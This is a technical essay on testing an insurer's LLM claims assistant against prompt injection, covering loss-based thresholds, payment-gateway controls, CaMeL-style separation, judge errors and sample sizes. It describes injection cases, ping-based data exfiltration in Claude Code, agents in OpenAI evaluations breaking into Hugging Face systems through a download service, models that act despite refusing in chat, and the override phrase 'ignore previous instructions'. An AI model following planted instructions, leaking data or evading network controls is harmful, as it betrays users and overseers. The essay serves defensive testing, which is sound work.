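A threshold of 1% is attractive because it is round and sounds small. The insurer can do better by starting from the loss it would tolerate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which deals with the misuse of AI for attacks that could kill people, calculates risk as the number of attacks a year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the expected harm per success. The insurer can count the harm in euros and solve for the probability:

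highest acceptable rate = tolerable loss per year ÷ (attempts per year × loss per success).

Suppose the insurer would tolerate losing 30,000 euros a year through disclosures, and each disclosure costs 15,000 euros. It expects five attackers a year to send 40 emails each, making 200 attempts in total. The highest acceptable success rate for those attempts is then 30,000 ÷ (200 × 15,000), or 1%.

At that rate the insurer should expect two disclosures a year. The head of claims ought to see the threshold as a yearly count too, because "two customers a year" may sound less acceptable than "1%". A data protection authority might not accept the threshold at all.

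The inputs are uncertain to different degrees. The tolerable loss is a management decision. The insurer can estimate the cost of a disclosure from past incidents, though an average would be misleading if one email could extract a thousand customers' records. The number of attackers is mostly a guess, since a new system has no history. It also depends on the result, because an attack that works will attract imitators. With the tolerable loss still at 30,000 euros, other guesses give very different thresholds:

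| Attackers a year | Emails from each | Cost of one disclosure | Highest acceptable rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40 | 5,000 euros | 3% |
| 5 | 40 | 15,000 euros | 1% |
| 50 | 40 | 15,000 euros | 0.1% |
| 50 | 400 | 15,000 euros | 0.01% |

The insurer could justify choosing 1% over 10%, but would struggle to justify choosing it over 0.5%. It can make one of the guesses more reliable by limiting how many emails the assistant will process from one sender, though a determined attacker will open more accounts.

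Defences behind the model affect the calculation as well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats an attack as a series of stages and multiplies the probabilities that each stage succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Suppose 4% of attack emails make the model write a reply containing another customer's data, and a filter on outgoing mail misses a quarter of those replies. Then 1% of attack emails get data out of the whole system. The insurer has to measure the filter on replies that real attacks produced, because an attack that disguises the data to get past the model may also get past the filter more often than an ordinary leak would.

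### A system that refuses everything

An assistant that answered every email with "A colleague will contact you" would pass every security criterion, because it would never disclose data or pay a false claim, but it would be useless. The insurer therefore also needs a counter-criterion, a minimum level of usefulness that the same version of the assistant must reach with the same filters switched on.

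Anthropic reports such a pair of measurements for its coding agent. It gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each. The model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%, so comparing only the refusals of malicious requests would make it look simply worse.

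The insurer could run the assistant on 300 genuine past claims and require it to reach the correct decision, without human help, on at least 90% of them. The sample should include some claims that look a little like attacks. A customer who writes "please ignore my last email, I got the date wrong" is giving the assistant an instruction, and an overly sensitive filter might block it. If the sample left out such claims, the insurer would discover the problem only after launch.

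### Three criteria for the claims assistant

The insurer settles on three security criteria, in addition to the minimum for usefulness:

- **A:** The payment service refuses every payment above 500 euros or to an account that is not on the policy.
- **B:** Disclosure of another customer's data has a true rate under 1% per attempt, with 95% confidence.
- **C:** Two skilled testers find no repeatable attack in ten working days.

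| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | Large or diverted payouts | Cost of a data leak | False claims paid, or a data leak by an unforeseen route |
| Event | The service accepts a forbidden payment | A reply contains another customer's data | An undue payment or a disclosure |
| Attacker | Anyone who controls the model's output | A stranger with an email account | A skilled and patient outsider |
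| Attacks | Forbidden requests sent straight to the service | An agreed set of single emails | Whatever the testers devise |
| Statistic | Number of forbidden payments accepted | Rate per attempt | Number of repeatable attacks found |
| Threshold | None | Under 1% | None in ten days |
| If missed | No launch | Launch without policy look-up | Staff approve every payment |

Criterion A contains no rate because the payment service is ordinary software, and one forbidden payment is enough to fail it. If the service passes, a stranger can no longer have money sent to their own account unless they first get that account added to the policy, so the testers should check how customers change their bank details. Criterion A does not cover a genuine customer who hides instructions in a false claim for 400 euros and has the money paid to their usual account.

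Criterion B relies on the definitions of the event, the attacker and the set of attacks. "With 95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a result good enough to pass would occur at most one time in twenty. Three disclosures in 400 attempts (0.75%) would not pass, even though the rate is below 1%, because a system with a true rate of exactly 1% would do at least that well more than 40% of the time. The set contains only single emails, so a pass would leave longer exchanges untested.

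Criterion C covers attacks that nobody thought of when agreeing on that set, including the customer's false claim for 400 euros. It measures security by the effort an attacker needs. Some AI developers have used similar measures for dangerous capabilities. For example, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes Meta referring to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find.

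"Repeatable" needs a definition too. The insurer could count an attack as repeatable if it succeeds at least twice in 20 more tries. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would meet this definition 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% only about a quarter of the time. "Skilled" might mean that the testers have previously broken into a comparable system, since a company could otherwise pass by hiring beginners.

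The economic justification for the ten days is weak. Two testers working for ten days at 1,000 euros a day each cost 20,000 euros, and an attacker who spent that much would need 40 undue payments of 500 euros to recover it. But a fraudster who values a day's work at 100 euros would need only four such payments, and one who shares the method with friends can spread the cost further.

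## Which requirements can be tested with a plain yes or no?

Criterion A requires the payment service to refuse every forbidden payment. It can be tested with a yes or no instead of a rate, because ordinary software that refuses a request today should refuse the same request tomorrow.

The insurer can set similar criteria for other software around the model: the service that authorises the assistant's other actions, the access rights on the documents it retrieves, the spending limits and the logs. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 requirements that an assessor should be able to verify and test. One requires agents' identity credentials to change on a defined schedule, which an assessor can check without prompting the model.

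### Testing the controls directly

OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm first that a control works in normal use. Otherwise, when an attack succeeds, they can't tell whether it defeated the control or the control never worked. They then send crafted requests straight to the gateway, the software that receives the model's requests and decides which to carry out. This bypasses the model, which might otherwise hide a fault in the gateway by not sending such requests.

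Besides a request for 501 euros, testers of the payment service should try 500.01 euros, a negative amount, an amount in another currency and a request with no account number. They could also send one approved request twice, or change the account after approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a design that addresses both of these cases, because each approval works only once and only for the exact action approved.

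Documents need a different test. The assistant finds policies by searching an index, a store of document passages. Testers query the index with different users' credentials and compare the results with what each user may see in the original files. If a search with Mr Horvat's credentials returns a passage from Mrs Novak's policy, the index fails, even if the model then declines to use the passage. According to OWASP AI Exchange, this is because the data has already left the area where access rules protect it. A differently worded email might get the model to reveal it.

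This test assumes that the assistant searches on behalf of one customer at a time. If it uses a single account that can read every policy, the index has no rule to enforce, and only the model's judgement protects Mrs Novak's data. Testers should also delete a document and check that it disappears from the index and any temporary copies.

Testers can check the logs by sending a forbidden request, confirming that the log records the refusal, and then trying to erase the entry using the assistant's own permissions. Refusals are worth recording because, as David C points out, attackers will probably have to refine their attack, and their failed requests may reveal them early.

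A yes-or-no test can still miss a fault. Suppose the insurer caps payments at 2,000 euros a day and has already paid 1,800 when two requests for 200 euros arrive at the same moment. If the service checks the total for both before recording either, it will pay both and exceed the cap. A tester who sends requests one at a time will never see this. Design review may also miss such faults. Jing's tests found four defects in the implementation that had not come up in design review.

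### Why the model is the wrong place for a guarantee

David C's December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre explains why engineers can't fix prompt injection the way they fix SQL injection. A website can use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritise their instructions or by marking which text is data. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is less promising, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

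David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". The article therefore recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

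*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes the same view and proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, with a separate check on every action that matters. It argues that if engineers remove an action from the permitted list, everything already excluded stays excluded, provided the software enforces the list correctly. Retraining a model to resist one attack gives no such assurance about other attacks. The insurer could also replace the model without affecting the payment service's result, as long as the service stays the same.

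### Designs that separate instructions from data

A gateway receives a request but no record of what led to it. A request to pay Mrs Novak 400 euros looks the same whether the reason is her flooded cellar or instructions planted in her email. Some designs therefore also limit what untrusted text can influence.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In a looser one, the model writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's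 address. Instructions planted in the calendar can't add a second email, but they can change the contents of the first.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, turns the plan into a computer program. One model sees the user's request, but not the untrusted text, and writes the program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a name or an amount. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A policy written in code allows or denies each action before it happens (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

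Control-flow integrity guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action the program doesn't contain, though the text may affect which branch runs. This holds only if the user's request is trustworthy. For the claims assistant, the trusted request would have to be the insurer's standing instruction to process a claim, with the email treated as data. If a developer passed the claimant's email to the planning model as the request, the claimant could choose which actions the program contains.

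The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and put a summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outside address. When the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

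### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many of 112 ordinary tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL. The tasks came from a benchmark on managing industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four others.

| Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
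| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

The average loss was 21.6 points. GPT-5.5's loss was small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 lost 13.4 points on a second benchmark. The researchers set no policies on individual actions, so these figures reflect only the separation, and strict policies could block more tasks. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unreadable invoice can decide to ask for another copy, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

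CaMeL's benefit may not show up in a measured attack success rate. On the second benchmark, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a buyer comparing only the numbers would see a drawback and no gain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this result as immunity, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested on a large scale. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

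Separation reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model must anticipate every window that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that protected agents retained up to 57% of an unprotected agent's performance when allowed five tries per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the protected version completed 62 at least once in five tries, but only 31 on the first. Five tries help only if someone can tell which one worked, and a payment sent on a failed try may be hard to recover.

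Claims handling is more predictable than operating a computer, so the insurer's system might lose less usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant with a sufficiently flexible plan to remain useful for most tasks, though they did not measure this. The insurer can measure its own loss by running the separated version on the same 300 past claims it uses for its minimum-usefulness criterion.

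### What an exact criterion leaves open

An attack may succeed without the agent taking a forbidden action. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their agent's plan included dismissing cookie notices, so the agent followed its plan, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The claims assistant's plan would have to include a step such as "if the policy covers the damage, pay", and the evidence of damage comes from the claimant. A customer who gets the second model to classify a dry cellar as flooded will be paid, even though the program is working as designed.

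The policy may also be wrong. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That suits a personal banking assistant, but it would block any claim where the amount comes from the claimant's email. The insurer could keep the rule for the recipient, whose account details are in the policy file, and relax it for amounts up to 500 euros. The insurer would need a separate counter for the daily total, because CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time.

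*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could have the agent leak secrets by hiding them in the address it looked up. A test of whether the software enforced its list of approved commands would have passed, because the mistake was including ping on the list.

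Even if the policy is right, some requests may never reach the check. In OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026, agents that couldn't connect directly to the internet got a shared software-download service to make requests for them, and eventually broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of direct connections alone could have found no problem. The insurer should ask whether the assistant has any other way to trigger a payment, such as an old interface that staff still use.

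Harmful text is harder to control because no gateway can recognise it reliably. Software can compare an amount with 500, but it has no equivalent test for whether a reply is misleading. A filter could block every reply that contains an account number, and testers could check that exactly, but no simple rule would catch a reply that wrongly tells a customer their cover has lapsed. Testers need a judge to assess such replies and a success rate to report the results. The insurer can reduce the problem by limiting what the model receives, since the assistant can't quote Mrs Novak's policy if the index never returns it.

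### Criterion A and the claims assistant

Suppose the testers send the payment service 200 different forbidden requests and it refuses them all. Then, even if an attacker controls everything the model does, each payment will be at most 500 euros and will go to an account on a policy, unless the service has a fault that the testers missed.

Criterion A limits the size of each payment but not how many payments the assistant makes. To limit the total, the insurer has to add a daily cap to the payment service and test it the same way. The figures in the table are based on an assumed cap of 2,000 euros and an attacker who sends 1,000 emails in a day, with every successful email requesting 500 euros.

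| Share of emails that hijack the assistant | Loss without a daily cap | Loss with the cap | Criterion A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 500 euros | 500 euros | Pass |
| 3% | 15,000 euros | 2,000 euros | Pass |
| 100% | 500,000 euros | 2,000 euros | Pass |

The payment service passes in every row, so the result doesn't show how often attackers hijack the assistant. The cap still lets the head of claims work out the most that undue payments could cost. If staff would notice the fraud within 14 days, that maximum is 28,000 euros, however often attacks succeed. It doesn't include the cost of leaked customer data, because that data never passes through the payment service.

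The cap counts genuine payments too, so an attacker could use it up by triggering four undue payments each morning. Honest customers would then have to wait for a member of staff or for the next day.

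## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and how often is that decision wrong?

The payment service either refuses a request or carries it out, so the insurer can read the result for criterion A from a log. For criterion B, a true disclosure rate under 1%, a judge must decide whether each of the assistant's 400 replies contains a fact about another customer, and a single wrong decision can turn a pass into a fail.

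### What different judges miss

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the model's output for particular words. In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) recalls that early versions of PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, looked for a password, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. The password search works unless the model disguises the password, for instance by spelling it backwards. Searching for refusals is less reliable. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 37 refusal phrases from earlier research, including "never" and "is not". With this list, a harmful answer containing "never" counts as a refusal, and a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases counts as a successful attack.

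A classifier is a model trained on examples to sort texts into categories such as "violent" or "harmless". It can miss harms outside its categories. OpenAI's Moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed in Wan and colleagues' test involved requests for misinformation. The classifier is also given the answer without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

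A language model can judge an answer against a written set of rules, called a rubric. It handles unexpected wording better, but Song's team found that it could flag off-topic answers as harmful and miss harmful content surrounded by disclaimers. According to Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, a page of PyRIT's documentation, such judges also tend to score "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb" too high because it mentions a bomb. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Security* that the text under review may contain instructions addressed to the judge.

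A rubric can also lack a category for the problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied ordinary defects, not attacks, in an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automated quality check reported none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind that check wrote 114 notes about faulty orders or confirmations. Its rubric had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice", a score the quality check did not use.

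Human judges understand context better, but they are slow and don't know every subject. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

Testers can often judge an attack on an agent by what happened rather than by what the agent wrote. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tasks, measures success by the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes a similar method that uses a language model only when the outcome is free text. The model sees a single field, such as the body of an email, and answers one yes-or-no question about it three times, and the majority answer is used.

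These checks are valuable because an agent's words and actions can differ. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to describe how to access patient records, yet retrieves them when it has the tool. In tests with 2,304 prompts, *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that behaviour with tools didn't match the refusal for up to 66% of the requests refused in chat. The claims assistant could likewise tell a fraudster that it can't pay and then pay anyway, and a judge that read only the reply would record a failed attack.

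A check of the system's state can be too narrow, however. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that exact checks miss attacks that succeed in substance but not in the expected form. If testers search outgoing emails for Mrs Novak's address, they will miss a reply that describes her house as the one opposite the station. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model scored the agents' runs and 15.4% when the scores came from checks of what the agent had done. Part of the gap may arise because the language model counted as a success any run in which the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the attacker's goal was not achieved.

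### How a judge's errors distort the rate

An observed attack success rate mixes real successes that the judge recognised with failures that it mistook for successes. As before, α is the true rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it flags. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows, the testers should expect to observe a rate of

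TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose the true disclosure rate is 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of successful attacks but wrongly flags 3% of failed ones. Out of 10,000 attack emails, 50 lead to a disclosure, and the judge catches 45 of them. It also flags about 299 of the 9,950 harmless replies. The testers therefore report 344 disclosures, or about 3.4%, nearly seven times the true rate. The assistant is good enough for criterion B but fails the test. No assistant could pass with this judge, because even one that never disclosed anything would score about 3%.

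Missed successes, by contrast, lower the observed rate. If a judge catches only 60% of disclosures and raises no false alarms, the observed rate is 0.6 times the true one. Testers who conclude from its verdicts that the rate is below 1% have shown only that the true rate is below about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6). By the insurer's earlier estimates, the yearly loss could then reach 50,000 euros, more than the 30,000 it would tolerate.

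A judge can also make different errors on different systems. The Microsoft researchers imagine two systems on which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives an observed success rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures, which gives 60%. A buyer would wrongly think the first system is safer. The researchers also cite a study of real models in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

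False positives add up when testers collect many responses for each goal and count the goal as reached if the judge flags any of them. With a 3% false-positive rate and 50 independent responses per goal, testers would count 78% of goals as reached even if every attack had failed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people checked 6,642 responses an automated judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 22% of them harmful. In one comparison, a method that generates many responses and keeps the worst seemed to be the strongest attack, but it had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses. That result probably overstates how often judges are wrong in everyday use, because one judge had already flagged every response in the sample as harmful. The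 study also can't show how many successful attacks the first judge missed.

### Results when only the judge changes

Researchers can isolate the judge's influence by having several judges score the same saved responses. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie* with Garak, a popular program that sends a model many known attacks and reports a success rate for each category. They ran 25 categories against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges, most of which match words or patterns, scored the responses. Grok 4.1, a language model, scored the same responses using a general rubric.

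Garak's judges and Grok gave different verdicts on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers then used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a referee for those 22 categories. Grok agreed with the referee 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, although Garak's judges agreed more often in four categories. The researchers estimate that a judge's errors could shift a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. Their method assumes that all of a judge's errors in a category are in the same direction, so the actual shift may be smaller. The referee also makes mistakes. It agreed with 93% of the labels that one researcher gave 200 responses by hand.

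Wan and colleagues compared eight judges on 2,080 responses. They collected the responses by sending 520 harmful requests to two older open models, using two kinds of attack. One researcher labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks, following rules written beforehand. By these labels, this attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

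The judges even disagreed about which model was safer. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation put it at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

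The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an attack as successful. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and above, but 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5. For testing tools, Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* gives a default cutoff of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fairly strict on the system under test.

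All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 labelled responses, but they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the researcher had found. The table shows the errors of five judges. The last column uses the error formula to calculate the success rate each judge would report for a system with a true rate of 0.5%, assuming the judge's error rates stayed the same.

| Judge | Missed, of 48 successes | Wrongly flagged, of 992 failures | Observed rate (labels: 4.6%) | Expected rate if the true rate is 0.5% |
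| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% | 1.2% |

OpenAI Moderation missed most of the successes, but its observed rate is only one point too high because it happened to produce about as many false alarms as misses. A plausible rate is therefore no evidence that the judge works. In the last column, only the HarmBench classifier is below 1%, and it missed 21 of the 48 successes.

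These are one person's labels for two old models, so the error rates don't transfer to the claims assistant. But they suggest that a false-positive rate of 2 or 3% is realistic, which is enough to make a test with a 1% threshold unreliable.

### Adding a second judge

Noumi and colleagues began their analysis after a red-teaming tool reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They illustrated how this can happen with a calculation for 1,000 attempts, of which 5% succeed. A word-matching judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures would report 45 real jailbreaks and 285 false ones, so about six out of seven reported jailbreaks would be false.

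A second judge then reviews only these 330 reports, confirming 85% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. About 67 reports remain, and 57% of them are real. The observed rate falls from 33% to 6.7%, much closer to the true 5%.

The second judge also rejects some real successes. The first judge alone misses 5 of the 50, and the pair misses about 12. Missing real successes is the more dangerous error for a company that wants to show that a rate is low. These figures are illustrative, since the researchers did not measure the error rates, and their own product did not yet have an independent second judge.

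The calculation is valid only if the two judges' mistakes are independent. The same model given a second prompt may repeat its errors. Combining different models may not help either. In Erez and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three language models agreed with the referee 88% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three did alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

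### Remedies and their cost

People can label a sample of responses by hand and compare the judge's verdicts with their labels. The sample should come from the target system, because a judge's error rates can differ between systems. Error rates can also change with the judge's settings, so PyRIT stores each accuracy figure with the judge's model, instructions and temperature.

Song's team and outside experts took months to produce and grade several hundred examples covering many kinds of harm. The insurer's question is narrower, and one person spending two minutes on each reply could read all 400 in about two working days. But very few replies would contain a disclosure. With a true rate of 0.5%, the testers would expect two, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 90% of disclosures from one that catches 60%. They could add 100 disclosures from a version of the assistant with its safeguards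 switched off, though these might be easier to spot than disclosures in a real attack.

With the judge's error rates in hand, testers can correct the observed rate by solving the error formula for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with error rates estimated from a labelled sample. In the earlier example, it corrects the observed 3.4% to 0.5%.

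At such low rates, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-positive rate. If the labelled sample had put that rate at 2% instead of 3%, the corrected success rate would be 1.6%, and the assistant would fail. At 3.5%, the corrected rate would be below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. Zhang and colleagues note that the correction can't recover the true rate if the judge reports no successes, as in the coffee-ordering case.

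It is simpler for the insurer to have a person read every reply the judge flags, which would be about 14 of the 400 in the example. This removes the false alarms but not the misses, so the person should also read a sample of the other replies.

The insurer can also make successful attacks easier to recognise. If all the claims in the test are invented, every payment is undue, so testers can identify successful attacks from the payment log. For disclosures, testers can fill a copy of the policy database with invented customers who have unusual names and account numbers, then search the replies for those names and numbers. Testers have to build a realistic copy of the system, and somebody still has to check the replies for paraphrases.

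Better automated judges can be cheap. In Erez and colleagues' study, replacing all of Garak's judges with a language model added $5.25 to a scan that cost $14 to $15. Replacing only the judges with the most room for improvement raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for 15 cents.

Publishing the rubric takes very little effort, yet of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's instructions, model version and cutoff, and considering results from more than one judge when comparing systems. The insurer's report should include its rule for what counts as a disclosure, so that readers can at least object if they think the rule is too strict or too lenient.

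### Which attempts count

Even if every verdict is correct, testers must decide how to treat attempts that produce no verdict, perhaps because a connection failed or the judge's answer was unreadable. The commercial tool documented in Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* leaves requests that end in an error out of the attack success rate. It also runs each attack several times, but counts it only once however often it succeeds.

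*Scoring Policy*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains the rules of the institute's testing software, Inspect, with an example of four test questions. The model gets one right and one wrong, one produces an error, and one gets an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of one half because it counts only the first two. The accuracy could instead be one third if the error occurred while the model was working and the tester had told Inspect to score unfinished work. *Beyond Instruction Override*, by other researchers, counts a check that crashes as false.

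Suppose the insurer's testers send 80 different attack emails five times each. Of the 400 attempts, 12 succeed, all using the same four emails. Another 40 produce an error, because eight emails crash the assistant every time.

| Counting rule | Successes counted | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors count as failed attacks | 12 of 400 | 3.0% |
| Errors are left out | 12 of 360 | 3.3% |
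| Errors are left out, and each email counts once | 4 of 72 | 5.6% |
| Errors count as successful attacks | 52 of 400 | 13.0% |

The third row follows the commercial tool's rules. The fourth is a worst case, but the insurer can't rule it out until someone finds out why those eight emails crash the assistant.

Judges may fail to return a verdict more often when an attack is working. Noumi and colleagues argue that responses that are blocked by the provider, cut short or partly compliant are disproportionately real successes, and they found that PyRIT recorded such unscoreable attempts as failed attacks. If 20% of successes and 2% of failures get no verdict and all of them are counted as failures, a judge that would otherwise catch 90% of successes catches only 72%. Excluding these attempts barely helps. With a true success rate of 5%, an otherwise perfect judge would report 4.1% if they are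 excluded and 4.0% if they are counted as failures.

The report should therefore include the number of attempts without a verdict next to the rate, along with the cause of each. The attack failed if the assistant's own filter blocked the reply, but the outcome is still unknown if the judge's provider refused to process it. DefectDojo, a tool for managing security findings, lists undetermined results from PyRIT as low-severity findings for a person to read.

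Users of Palo Alto Networks' tool can correct a verdict and recalculate the attack success rate. The exported report keeps the original verdict, the correction, the time and the name of the person who made it. A company that wants to pass has a reason to recheck only the attacks judged successful, and if it does, its corrections can only lower the rate.

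## How many attempts are needed to show that a rate is low enough?

Criterion B requires 95% confidence that the assistant's true disclosure rate is under 1% per attempt. Whether a test can show this depends on how many attempts it includes and how many disclosures the insurer allows. The simplest calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that each attempt is drawn independently from the agreed set of attacks.

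### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the testers send *n* attack emails and none leads to a disclosure. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 1%, 100 emails would produce no disclosures 37% of the time, so seeing none in 100 emails is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

For 95% confidence, an assistant with a rate of exactly *p* must have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

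(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the insurer needs 299 clean attempts.

When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Conversely, if *n* attempts produce no successes, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

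The usual error bars don't work when the observed rate is zero or close to it. They are the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*), so if none of 299 emails causes a leak, they have no width and imply that the assistant never leaks. For three disclosures in 400 attempts, they run from −0.1% to 1.6%, although a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For three disclosures in 400 attempts, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 2.2%.

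A threshold ten times stricter needs about ten times as many attempts:

| Threshold per attempt | Clean attempts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared these requirements with eight published sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 0.1% would have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without giving one.

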